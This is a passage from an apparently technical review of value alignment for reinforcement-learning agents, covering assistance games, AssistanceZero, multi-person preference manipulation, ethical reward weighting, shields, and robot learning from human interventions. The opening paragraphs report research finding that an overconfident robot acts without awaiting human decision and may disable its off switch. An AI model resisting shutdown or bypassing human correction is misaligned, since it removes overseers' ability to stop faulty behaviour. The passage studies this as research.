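Suppose the delivery robot finds a shortcut through a kitchen. It believes there is a 70% chance that using the shortcut is worth 3 to the person and a 30% chance that it is worth −5. Taking the shortcut immediately has an expected value of 0.6. If the robot waits for the person's decision, and the person always decides correctly, they will allow the shortcut only when it is worth 3, so waiting has an expected value of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational person to decide, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the plan could turn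 out either well or badly.

If the person decides wrongly one time in five, however, waiting is worth only 1.38, though that is still better than going. But if the robot is 99% sure that the shortcut is good, going at once is worth 2.92 and waiting only 2.37, so the robot would go without waiting for the person's decision. This is dangerous if the robot's confidence comes from a faulty model, because the person then has no chance to correct it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when the person's rationality is limited, a robot without uncertainty will disable its off switch.

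*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that a robot can leave its off switch alone and still be impossible to correct. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more, the person first. The person wants both new blocks beside the stack. The robot gives this shape a probability of 30% and expects an L, which needs one new block beside the stack and one on top.

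If the robot assumes the person acts as if alone, it will build the L whatever the person does. When the person puts a block on top, the robot puts one at the side. When the person puts a block at the side, the robot puts its block on top, because the probability of the right shape has risen to only 46%. Someone who wanted an L might also have started at the side.

A robot that expects informative moves does better, because it can reason that someone who wanted an L would have put the first block on top to make that clear, so a block at the side must mean the other shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal strategy whenever the person can signal each goal with a different action without losing reward. The calculation is fast, but the proof assumes that the person almost never errs. They tested the method only on this block-building example.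 Earlier critics objected that such a robot may be more sensitive to whether people intend to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it at least responds more to what people do.

### A limit on the loss from learning together

These results describe good strategies but do not explain how two players could learn them. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give the first efficient learning algorithms with a proof for a repeated version of the game. Each of its T rounds has three steps:

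1. The person sees their current wish, which may change from round to round, and takes an action.
2. The assistant sees the action but not the wish, and responds.
3. Both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1, and the assistant sees how large it was.

For example, the person might press one of five buttons, and the robot might respond by taking one of five routes. The robot is not given the meanings of the buttons in advance.

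To measure success, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the pair with the best fixed pair of rules in hindsight. One rule assigns an action to each wish, and the other assigns a response to each action. The α-assistance regret is

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of rules) − (total reward actually earned).

The theorem uses α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If the best rules would have earned 900 over 1,000 rounds, the target is about 569, and a pair that earned 500 has a regret of about 69. A pair with no regret may still miss about 37% of the reward the best rules would have earned.

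The person's algorithm uses all past wishes to calculate a joint plan for the person's actions and the robot's responses, and the person carries out their half. The robot never sees the plan. It runs a separate standard learner for each button and updates that learner with the reward that followed. The robot has to relearn what the buttons mean every time the plan changes, so the person's algorithm changes plans only about √T times in T rounds. The robot's loss grows as √(rounds × plan changes), which gives √(T × √T) = T^(3/4).

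The factor of 0.63 comes from the difficulty of choosing the robot's responses. If a robot can bring any one of many toolkits but the person has only k signals, the robot can use at most k different toolkits. The players therefore need the k toolkits that together cover the most jobs. Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 63% of the best possible coverage is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that an efficient learner with a better factor would give a fast randomised algorithm for this problem. Every problem in NP would then have a fast randomised algorithm (RP = NP), which most specialists doubt.

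This limit applies to algorithms that must stay fast as the game grows. With five buttons and five routes, the robot has only 5⁵ = 3,125 possible response rules, and a computer could evaluate them all.

### The bound with five actions each

If the person has M_H actions and the assistant has M_A, the regret is at most of order

M_H^(5/4) × M_A^(3/4) × T^(3/4) × log(M_A T) + M_A M_H √T.

If each member of the pair has five actions, the leading term is 25 × T^(3/4), leaving out the logarithm, which exceeds T until T reaches 25⁴ = 390,625 rounds. The pair can never earn more than T, so the bound is uninformative for shorter interactions. Regret can never exceed 0.63T, which raises the threshold to about 2.4 million rounds. Including a natural logarithm raises even the first threshold to over 200 billion rounds, and the theorem leaves a further constant unspecified.

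The players can do better if they agree beforehand on a code that lets the person spell out a new plan with a sequence of actions. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret then grows as √T, and the bound falls below T after 2,500 rounds.

In both versions, the guarantee holds only if the person follows the prescribed algorithm. People do not recalculate an optimal joint plan before pressing a button, so the theorem gives no bound for a robot paired with an ordinary person. The theorem also assumes that wishes do not depend on what the players do. If an adversary chose each wish after seeing the history, a pair with five buttons and six possible wishes could lose at least a third of a point per round compared with the best fixed rules, however long they played. No adversary chooses a real person's wishes, but they do change in response to the help the person gets.

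### AssistanceZero

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people with no training. The person and the assistant build a house in a copy of the building game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Only the person sees the blueprint. Each correct placement or removal of a block adds 1 to the score, and each incorrect one subtracts 1. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work on assistance games.

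Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with PPO. Early in training, an assistant that doesn't know the goal mostly places wrong blocks, so it learned to build almost nothing. They then developed AssistanceZero, which separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. It trains one network to predict likely good actions, the expected future reward, the probable block at each position in the finished house, and the person's probable next action. A tree search uses these predictions to simulate possible continuations and choose an action. If the network predicts an 80% chance that a brick belongs somewhere, placing it has an expected immediate reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. At 40%, the expected immediate reward is −0.2, and the assistant does better to wait for more evidence.

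The assistant practised with a simulated person, so that simulation had to be realistic. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared eight models:

- Models trained only to maximise reward finished about 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%.
- Models trained only to imitate the recordings predicted individual actions well but finished at most 18%.
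- Models that combined imitation with tree search finished 40% to 44%.

They chose a combined model. Assistants trained with the reward-maximising models did worst when paired with other simulated people, which is practical evidence that a wrong model of human behaviour can do harm.

The study then compared AssistanceZero with two baselines modeled on how developers train language models. One, called pretraining, learned to predict what a builder would do next. The other was the same model after fine-tuning on recordings of an expert human assistant. All three worked with the chosen simulated person.

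| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretraining | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In the human study, after a practice round, 16 participants each built one house alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants praised how it responded to corrections. After someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the other wrong blocks.

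Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a full baseline that learns from comparisons, so their study does not show that assistance games beat that approach. They argue that people would struggle to compare single actions such as moving left or up. The fine-tuned baseline also had recordings from only about nine sessions with the expert, while AssistanceZero could practise in simulation with the blueprint available for scoring. Each participant received a complete blueprint, so the study did not test whether the assistant could help someone who was still deciding what to build.

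### What the theorem and the experiment establish

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' theorem covers every sequence of wishes set in advance, including the worst, but it requires the person to follow a cooperative algorithm and a reward to be visible after every round. After training, AssistanceZero worked with ordinary people, observing only their actions and the blocks, but this evidence comes from 16 people and one kind of task, and it does not provide a bound on how badly the assistant might do with the next person.

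The theorem doesn't explain AssistanceZero's success either. In the theorem, each player takes one action per round, whereas building a house can take 1,500 steps towards a single goal. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues list long interactions under a fixed preference as a possible extension.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework to language-model assistants, again without a bound on the error. Its assistant asks a question only if the answer should improve the result by more than the interruption worsens it. In the kitchen example, a reliable answer raises the expected value from 0.6 to 2.1, so the robot should ask if the interruption lowers the value by less than 1.5. On a household planning benchmark, the assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned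 to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. A language model played the users, so these results are weaker evidence about real people than the Minecraft study.

### Several people with conflicting wishes

When a robot assists several people, the players no longer share a single reward. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that tries to maximise a combination of everyone's rewards, such as their sum, while each person wants it to favour their own reward. A person may then gain by misrepresenting what they want.

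A robot that helps several people can't always avoid giving them a reason to mislead it about what they want. Fickinger and colleagues apply a 1973 theorem by Gibbard to the case where demonstrations matter little to people compared with what the robot does later. If the robot follows a deterministic rule, and each person has a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do, the rule must either allow only two outcomes or let one person decide. In a grid experiment with a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, a simulated person gained by giving a misleading demonstration when the other person's wishes conflicted with theirs.

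Even if everyone honestly demonstrates their favourite corridor, the robot can choose the one with less total value. Suppose two colleagues value the dry corridor at 0.51 and the wet one at 0.49, while a third values the wet corridor at 1 and the dry one at 0. The robot sees two people demonstrate the dry corridor and one demonstrate the wet. But the dry corridor has a total value of 1.02 and the wet one 1.98, so a robot that follows the majority loses 0.96 on every delivery. Fickinger and colleagues prove that regret can grow in proportion to time in this way when there are several people, whereas it is zero with one perfectly rational person.

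A proposed remedy is shared control, in which people take turns operating the robot. Each choice has real consequences, so a person who gives a misleading demonstration gets a worse outcome on that turn. Suppose a person's best option is worth 0.6 to them and their next best is worth 0.5. If they choose something other than their best option in 10% of 60 turns, they lose at least 6 × 0.1 = 0.6, which is as much as they could gain from influencing one later action by the robot. With more than 60 turns, a person who misleads the robot that often loses more than they could gain.

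The theorem assumes that the robot then acts only once. If it acted 1,000 times, the same reasoning would require over 60,000 turns per person, and people would do most of the work the robot was supposed to take over.

Fickinger and colleagues also design a rule that encourages people to reveal their full ranking of the options. The robot carries out a person's choice only if that person has not chosen it before, so they have to move down their list. In the worst case, the best possible total reward exceeds what this rule achieves by a factor of order √(M log M) for M options. For five options that factor is about 2.8, ignoring constants, so the group could get roughly a third of the best total. Fickinger and colleagues describe the overall problem of preventing manipulation as open.

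## Writing moral rules and several values into the reward

An agent trained on a single reward can make up for any finite penalty by collecting more reward elsewhere, so a delivery robot may accept a few collisions to save time. A designer who wants some values to come first can score them separately and look for a weight that gives them priority, or enforce them as rules outside the reward.

### Rewards with several components

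A multi-objective MDP gives the agent a list of rewards at each step, for example one for the task and one for safety. Each policy has a list of returns, and often no policy is best on all of them. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) recommend using lists of rewards for agents that must deal with conflicting values.

The simplest way to choose a policy is to multiply each return by a weight and add up the results, because any standard algorithm can then train on the sum. However, the weights depend on the units. If the builder switches from recording delays in seconds to minutes without changing the weights, each delay counts a sixtieth as much. A weighted sum also can't select some compromises. If three policies have returns of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), no pair of positive weights makes the middle one best. A lexicographic order avoids weights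 by comparing policies on the most important value first and using the next value only to break ties.

*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review by Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, found three common approaches among methods that put ethics into the reward or objective. Some researchers add an ethical reward to the task reward, some only penalise unethical behaviour, and some reward benefit to a group of agents. The review argues that researchers should now accept that these techniques can produce much ethical behaviour, and concentrate on how to represent ethics in the objectives and constraints.

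### Finding a weight that puts morality first

In 2021, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, proved that a weighted sum can give a moral component full priority. They divide the reward into three parts:

- R₀ rewards the task.
- R_N is zero or negative and penalises breaking a norm.
- R_E is zero or positive and rewards praiseworthy actions.

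A policy is ethical if no other policy has a higher expected total of R_N, and none has a higher expected total of R_E. It is ethical-optimal if it also earns the most task reward of all ethical policies. An ethical embedding is a positive weight w for which every optimal policy under the reward

R₀ + w(R_N + R_E)

is ethical-optimal.

Such a weight exists for any finite MDP that has at least one ethical policy. Each unethical deterministic policy falls short on the moral components by some fixed amount, so a large enough weight makes it worse than an ethical policy. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so the largest weight that any of them requires works for all of them.

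The condition can fail when norms and praise conflict. Suppose a robot can earn praise by helping someone who has fallen, but to do so it must enter a room that a norm forbids it to enter. No policy then achieves the best possible total on both parts, so the theorem does not apply.

To find the weight, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use three steps:

1. Compute the policies that are optimal for at least one value of w.
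2. Pick out the ones with the highest moral returns.
3. Solve for the values of w at which these beat all the others from every state.

They demonstrate this on a small game in which litter blocks an agent's way to its goal.

| What the agent does | Task return | Norm return | Praise return | Optimal when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the litter at another agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
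| Moves it without hitting the other agent | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Puts it in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set w to 0.71, and an agent trained with Q-learning, a standard method for small tables of states, learned to use the bin. At that weight, using the bin has a total return of 2.294, only 0.024 more than the next best policy. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes the method's goal as finding a weight that interferes with learning as little as possible, which naturally leads to small margins.

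*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several moral values. In the paper's example, an autonomous vehicle balances safety, comfort and achievement. Its behaviour depends on how the designer ranks these values, and the mathematics does not determine which ranking is right.

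### When learning is not exact

Suppose policy A sends the delivery robot through a crowded lobby and scores 10 on the task and 0 morally. Policy B goes around the lobby and scores 6 on the task and 4 morally. If the moral score has weight w, A's total is 10 and B's is 6 + 4w, so B has the higher total when w is above 1. At w = 1.1, B's total is 10.4, but a learner that overestimates A's return by 1 chooses A.

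A guarantee of near-optimal performance does not solve this problem, because A is 0.4 worse than B and so satisfies a guarantee with epsilon set to 1. A policy that crosses the lobby on one run in a hundred loses only 0.004 on average, so training does little to eliminate those runs.

Q-learning with a table approaches the exact values if it tries every action often enough, so even a margin of 0.024 is eventually sufficient. Deep networks have no such guarantee. In *An approximate process for designing ethical environments with multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Mayoral Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2024) write that, as far as they know, no deep reinforcement learning algorithm preserves the embedding's guarantees. Their group includes all three designers of the original method.

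A larger weight gives more room for error; at w = 2, for example, B leads by 4. But the weight also multiplies any error in the estimated moral return, and Mayoral Macau and colleagues warn that very large rewards can make deep learning unstable and lead agents to ignore the task.

Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, therefore find the weight by trial. They train a reference policy with an algorithm that puts the moral reward first, then look for the lowest weight that brings the agents' total moral return within 4 of the reference policy's. They search between 0 and 10, halving the range each time, and train a new policy at every weight they try.

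The weight search was tested on a game in which five agents gather apples to survive. Only efficient agents can survive alone, but they can donate spare apples to a shared box. The search gave a weight of 2.5 for the moral reward when two agents were efficient and 1.72 when four were. With two efficient agents, all five survived in 100% of runs when new agents were trained with the chosen weight, compared with 10% when agents were trained without a moral reward. With four efficient agents, the rates were 98% and 66%. Weights of 5 or more reduced the task return and barely improved the moral return.

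This is good evidence that the approach can work with deep networks, though it took seven training runs for each version of the game. But the tolerance of 4 is about a tenth of the reference policy's moral return in the first version, so agents that donate noticeably less can still pass the test. The search also relies on every weight above a working one working too, which may not be true when training deep networks.

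### Constraints, supervisors and formal methods

Constrained reinforcement learning maximises the task return while keeping the expected number of violations below a limit. A common method subtracts a penalty λ from the reward for each violation. It raises λ when recent episodes exceed the limit on average and lowers it when they stay below. The algorithm only has to count violations, so it does not need a model of the environment. But the limit applies to the average, and the agent may exceed it during training.

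A supervisor, or shield, checks each action before the robot takes it and replaces any action that would break a formal rule. This works from the first day of training. To enforce a speed limit, the supervisor needs only the current state and the proposed speed. To enforce a rule against hitting people, it must also predict where each action will lead. Predicting one step ahead may not be enough, because a robot on a wet floor can already be moving too fast to stop. The supervisor must slow the robot down earlier, which requires a model of how far the robot slides.

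Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, object that shielding puts safety in the machinery around the agent without making the agent itself safer. If the supervisor fails, the policy may have no tendency to follow the rule. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) instead trains the agent to comply, by learning one value function for the task and another for compliance with a set of norms, then combining them with a weight. The guarantee comes from the embedding theorem, so it also depends on exact optimisation.

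Formal methods can also produce or check a whole policy. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) explain in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* that a builder can write requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. One requirement might be that a robot carrying a parcel never enters the wet corridor before delivering it. Synthesis constructs a policy that satisfies the requirement, and model checking tests an existing policy against it. Both rely on a model of the environment's transitions. If the model assumes a 1% chance of slipping and the real chance is 5%, a policy that satisfies the requirement in the model may not satisfy it in practice.

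Builders can also combine separately verified policies by stating what each one requires and guarantees. Suppose a corridor policy reaches the door with at least 20% battery in 99% of runs, and a door policy completes 99% of the deliveries that start with at least that much battery. Together they complete at least 98% of deliveries if both figures are correct.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it needs to know about the environment |
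|---|---|---|
| Ethical embedding | Every exactly optimal policy puts the moral components first | The transition probabilities, to calculate the weight |
| Constrained learning | Average violations stay within the limit if training finds a solution | Only which events count as violations |
| Supervisor | No action breaks the rule, if a permitted action always exists | The current state and, for rules about outcomes, where actions lead |
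| Formal synthesis and composition | The policy meets the written requirements in the model | The transitions and, for composition, the conditions in which each policy starts |

### Fixed rules and learned manners

Rules that people can write down do not cover everything that they expect, such as how sharply a considerate driver accelerates. Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *HAVA*, combine a supervisor for written rules with social norms learned from data. The supervisor replaces any forbidden action with the closest permitted one. The agent can break the social norms, but doing so damages its reputation, a number w between 0 and 1 that changes at every step:

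new w = min(w + α(eʷ − 1) + 0.001, δ)

The value of δ is 1 if the action follows both kinds of norm, and falls to 0 as the action moves further from what they allow. A violation lowers the reputation at once, and good behaviour restores it gradually. Full recovery takes 4 steps when α is 10 and 45 when α is 0.1. HAVA multiplies positive task rewards by the reputation, w, and negative ones by 2 − w. With a reputation of 0.3, a reward of 10 becomes 3 and a reward of −1 becomes −1.7.

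Whether this deters violations depends on α. In a small grid, the shortest path crossed a lawn, which violated the social norms. With α = 10, that path had a return of 86, against 67 for the path around the lawn. With α = 5, the shortest path's return fell to 15, but a path that crossed less of the lawn had the highest return, 75. Among the values tested, the path around the lawn had the highest return of the three only when α was 1.2 or lower.

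Varys and colleagues also trained an agent to drive through a busy junction in a traffic simulator. Simulated human drivers took 217 to 225 time steps, and HAVA with α = 0.1 took about 225. Both the written rules and the learned norms mattered in this test. An agent with only the rules took 150 steps and accelerated very abruptly. One with only the norms took about 160 and crossed without stopping for traffic that had priority.

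The evidence that HAVA drives like a person is weaker. A statistical test found no significant difference between its trajectories and those of the human drivers (p = 0.42), but this does not prove that they match. The "human" drivers also followed the same car-following model that supplied HAVA's safety rules, with different top speeds and accelerations. The simulator provided every vehicle's position, whereas a supervisor on a real road would have to estimate positions from its sensors.

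### Limits on every step

Holgado-Sánchez, Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithms for learning value-aligned policies considering admissibility relaxation*, study a tanker that delivers water to four villages during a drought. The reward is higher when water per person is more equal across the villages, and is at most 1. A plan with a high average reward could still leave one village without water for a while, so they define two rules that apply at each step. One allows an action only if the resulting equality is within 0.1 of the best that any available action would produce. The other requires equality to stay above 0.7.

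The first rule works like a supervisor, and applying it requires predicting the result of every possible delivery. The second rule cannot always hold, because a run may start below 0.7, so the algorithm subtracts a penalty for each step below that level, weighted by a multiplier λ as in constrained learning.

In the main test, always choosing the most equal next state led to an average equality of only 0.71, and the tanker never visited the smallest village. A policy trained with the first rule averaged 0.84 but fell below 0.7 once. A policy trained with both rules averaged 0.81 and never fell below 0.7.

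Results from 1,000 random starting points were less favourable. Both of these trained policies fell below 0.7 in about 5.6% of steps. A policy trained without either rule, but run with the first rule applied, did so in 3.65% of steps and had a higher average equality. The penalty helped when the researchers tightened the first rule from 0.1 to 0.01 without retraining. The policy trained with both rules then fell below 0.7 in 3.6% of steps, compared with at least 18% for each of the other two learned policies.

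The penalty formula of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues doesn't guarantee a preference for paths without violations, although they write that it does. The formula caps the penalty weight λ at the average reward divided by the average violation rate. With values of 0.82 and 5.6%, the cap is 14.6. At that cap, a path with an average reward of 0.9 and violations in 1% of steps would score 0.9 − 0.146 = 0.754, more than a path with no violations and an average reward of 0.72.

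### Judging each episode

Suppose one robot has one minor collision every day, while another has ten on 10% of days and none on the rest. Both average one a day, so a weighted sum or a limit on the average treats them alike. Singh and colleagues argue that treating them alike is wrong for ethical harms, because good behaviour in one episode does not undo harm in another.

Their method applies the trade-off to each episode separately. For an episode with task return R and v violations, the score with a budget of one violation is

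R × logistic(12 × (1.5 − v)) − v.

An episode with a return of 34 scores about 33 with one violation, but about −2 with two. Other episodes cannot make up for the loss. The agent also observes its running totals, so it can tell whether it has used up its budget.

Singh and colleagues tested this in Craftax, a survival game in which killing harmless animals is an easy way to get food. Without ethical training, the agent killed at least one harmless animal in 95% of episodes. They then compared agents with similar average returns, using three training runs per method and about 2,400 test episodes.

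| Training objective | Average return | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |
| Limit on the average | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Budget for each episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |

Giving the weighted-sum agent the same running totals did not produce the same improvement, which suggests that the objective was responsible. However, the middle agent's limit was an average of 0.5 kills per episode, so its training did not require it to avoid episodes with two kills. The difference was larger in a second task, which limited how much wood the agent could harvest. The per-episode agent exceeded the limit by more than one unit in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the agent with a limit on the average. But one training run failed in the second task, and all the results come from a single game.

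The distinction matters more when learning is imperfect or the task makes some violations unavoidable. Otherwise, an exact ethical embedding also satisfies a per-episode standard, because R_N is never positive and an average of zero therefore means that no episode contains a violation.

Singh and colleagues also tried learning the per-episode score from comparisons labelled by their rule. In a third task, no recorded episode contained more than one violation, and the learned score ranked some episodes with three violations above similar ones with one. This is the coverage problem of learned rewards again, which a hand-written rule avoided here.

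### The objection from virtue ethics

Ghasemi and Crowley criticise both rules and rewards from the standpoint of virtue ethics, which focuses on character more than on duties or outcomes. They argue that rules often fail in ambiguous or changing situations and do not give an agent lasting good habits. They also argue that a single reward hides conflicts between values and encourages agents to exploit it. They want researchers to train agents to have stable dispositions, such as honesty, and test whether these last when the incentives or the agent's partners change. Their paper proposes this approach but reports no experiments.

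One method penalises a policy for departing from a "virtue prior", a policy that represents good behaviour. The agent maximises its expected reward minus λ times the mean squared difference between its action probabilities and the prior's. Suppose an honest answer has a reward of 0, a lie has a reward of 1, and the prior is honest 90% of the time. With λ = 10, the best policy is honest 85% of the time. If the reward for lying rises to 5, the best policy is honest only 65% of the time. The penalty reduces the effect of incentives on the policy but doesn't remove it.

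A defender of rewards can point out that this virtue is itself a term in a scalar objective. Ghasemi and Crowley recognise this and ask whether any reinforcement learning agent can avoid reducing ethics to a single number. The Craftax study, which they co-authored, suggests that a single number need not be the main problem, because its per-episode score is also a single number but prevents good episodes from compensating for bad ones.

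Defenders of rules can reply that a written rule is easier to check than a disposition. Ghasemi and Crowley's own design keeps a hard filter for non-negotiable constraints, and the agent chooses between a virtuous and an outcome-focused policy only after an action has passed that filter. The filter does not answer their point about ambiguity, since someone still has to decide what it should forbid in situations its designers did not foresee.

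Their test of changing the incentives is useful whichever side is right. If crossing the lobby becomes worth 12 instead of 10, the weight needed to favour the detour rises from 1 to 1.5. An agent that keeps learning with a weight of 1.1 will start crossing the lobby unless a supervisor blocks it.

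## Training physical robots from human feedback

Most of the agents described so far learned in a simulator, where a failed run does no damage and the next one starts at once. On a physical robot, every run takes real time, someone has to put the objects back afterwards, and a bad movement can break the gripper or whatever it is holding. Nabail and colleagues, for example, trained each simulated agent for a million steps. An arm that makes 20 movements a second would need about 14 hours for one such run and 58 days for a hundred, not counting resets.

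A physical robot also has less information to learn from. A real arm usually works from camera images instead of exact positions, and its only reward may be a 1 when an image classifier labels the task complete. Training in simulation first, as Cao and colleagues did, avoids some of these problems, but only for tasks that a simulator can reproduce. In *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026) ran all their experiments on real arms, partly because cloth is still difficult to simulate accurately.

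Someone usually has to stand beside the robot during training, and that person can take control when it starts to go wrong. Several recent systems treat each intervention as a comparison in which the person's movement was better than the one the robot had chosen in that position. This locates the error much more precisely than comparing two whole runs, and it takes no extra labelling time because the person is already there. However, the algorithm only infers that the person's movement was better. The person may have taken over out of nervousness or moved clumsily once in control.

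### Interventions as preferences

Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, train a Franka robot arm from two signals. Soft actor-critic, the algorithm that PEBBLE uses, learns from a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. A second update learns from interventions. Whenever the operator overrides the robot with a 3D mouse, the system stores the operator's action a_p and the rejected action a_w. It then adjusts the policy to reduce

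g(s) × [distance(a, a_p) − distance(a, a_w)],

where a is the action that the policy now chooses in that state. The gate g(s) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the preference counts.

A separate network learns the gate. In states where the operator intervened, the gate's target is logistic(Q(s, a_p) − Q(s, a)), so the preference has less influence as the policy's action improves. In states from ordinary running, the target is 0, which discourages the system from applying the operator's advice to situations the operator never judged. For example, if someone steers the delivery robot away from a puddle, and the estimated return is 0.9 for the person's action and 0.2 for the robot's, the target is 0.67. It falls to 0.5 once the robot's action is just as good. Because the task reward is at most 1, the target should stay roughly between 0.27 and 0.73, apart from the effect of the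 algorithm's bonus for randomness. The operator's preference therefore keeps some influence even when the value estimates contradict it.

Mo and colleagues tested the arm on three tasks: pressing a bell from above without tipping it over, pushing a ball whose path depended on friction, and moving a sandbag that changed shape as the gripper lifted it. The table gives success rates after training, when the arm worked without human help.

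| Method | How it uses interventions | Bell | Ball | Sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Copies them, without a task reward | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HACO | Learns values from them, without a task reward | 0% | 6% | 4% |
| HIL-SERL | Adds them to the data for ordinary reinforcement learning | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| PVP, modified | Adjusts value estimates to favour them | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| SIL-RI | Keeps the policy close to them | 100% | 46% | 66% |
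| OHP-RL | Treats them as gated preferences | 100% | 70% | 68% |

The paper doesn't give the number of operators or test runs. Every rate is a multiple of 2%, which would fit 50 runs per task. If so, OHP-RL leads SIL-RI by one run on the sandbag and by 12 on the ball.

When Mo and colleagues removed the task reward and trained on preferences alone, success on the bell task fell from 100% to 34%. The preferences in this system help the robot learn a task defined by a separate reward, rather than replacing that reward as they would in preference-based reinforcement learning.

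In another test, the operator gave less helpful interventions on the sandbag task, moving the arm somewhere safe rather than to a good position for the task. SIL-RI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, and OHP-RL's from 68% to 52%. Retreating is better than what the robot was about to do, but it is a poor action to copy, so a method that learns only from which action was better has an advantage.

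In the bell task, the preference signal also seemed to change how the arm moved. Without it, the arm tended to rush and often moved sideways near the bell. With it, the arm came down from above, as the operator wanted. Mo and colleagues show this with example paths but do not report how often each behavior occurred.

### Credit for a run that a person rescued

Interventions can also make the ordinary reward misleading. Suppose the delivery robot turns into the wet corridor, a person steers it back, and the parcel arrives dry. The run counts as a success, so a standard algorithm credits every step, including the wrong turn. With a discount factor of 0.98 and 50 steps to go, the wrong turn receives a value of about 0.36, although the person saved the delivery.

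Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, designed a system called PACT to remove this undeserved credit. It works in four steps:

1. Before training, a network learns from 20 demonstrations to estimate how much of the task is complete, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. After a run with an intervention, the system looks for a point before the takeover where estimated progress drops by more than 0.045 within four steps. It marks the steps from there until progress recovers or the person takes over.
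3. It compares the estimated values of the robot's action and the person's action at the takeover. If the robot's is higher, the estimates contradict the person, and PACT subtracts the difference from the value targets of the marked steps. The last marked step loses the full difference and the first loses 5% of it.
4. It moves the policy towards the person's action and away from the rejected one.

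If the estimates are 0.6 for the robot's action and 0.4 for the person's, the targets fall by 0.2 at the end of the marked segment and by 0.01 at the start. If the estimate for the person's action is already higher, the targets do not change.

Liu and colleagues trained a Galaxea A1X arm on five tasks: pressing a toaster handle, inserting a block, picking out a banana, putting an eggplant on a plate, and moving a part from one peg to another. They compared PACT only with HIL-SERL, the method it builds on.

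| Average over five tasks | HIL-SERL | PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Final success rate | 58.0% | 82.5% |
| Share of training steps under human control | 47.1% | 32.3% |
| Training time | 80.7 minutes | 63.0 minutes |

The paper's headline gain of 24.5% in success rate is in percentage points. Training was also 1.3 times faster. Much of the gain comes from the peg task, where success rose from 10% to 62.5%. The average gain over the other four tasks is 17.5 points. The paper does not state how many people operated the robot or how many test runs each rate represents.

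It is less clear that PACT makes the value estimates more accurate. Liu and colleagues compared the estimates for marked segments with the returns that followed. HIL-SERL's estimates were above the observed returns on all five tasks, by 0.02 to 0.11. PACT's were below them on all five, by 0.04 to 0.15, and were further off than HIL-SERL's on four. PACT's low estimates may not be a fault, because the observed return includes the person's rescue and so overstates what the robot could have earned alone. The success rates are better evidence for the correction. After 30 minutes on the block task, the full system succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 80% without step 4 and 60% without the value correction.

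### Stepping in before the mistake

A person who corrects a robot only after a visible error mostly teaches it how to recover. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* that a robot trained on many recoveries may start making recovery movements when nothing has gone wrong. In their system, PHIL, the operator wears a headset that shows the arm's next 30 planned actions (1.5 seconds of movement) as a path in the room. If the path looks wrong, the operator takes over before the arm follows it.

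During the takeover, the policy produces a new plan every half second, but the arm does not carry it out. PHIL counts a plan as rejected if the operator stays in control after seeing it. It pairs each rejected plan with the 30 actions the arm actually took from the same position, so nobody has to return the robot to an earlier position to try an alternative. Some rejected plans may have been acceptable, because an operator halfway through a movement will probably finish it.

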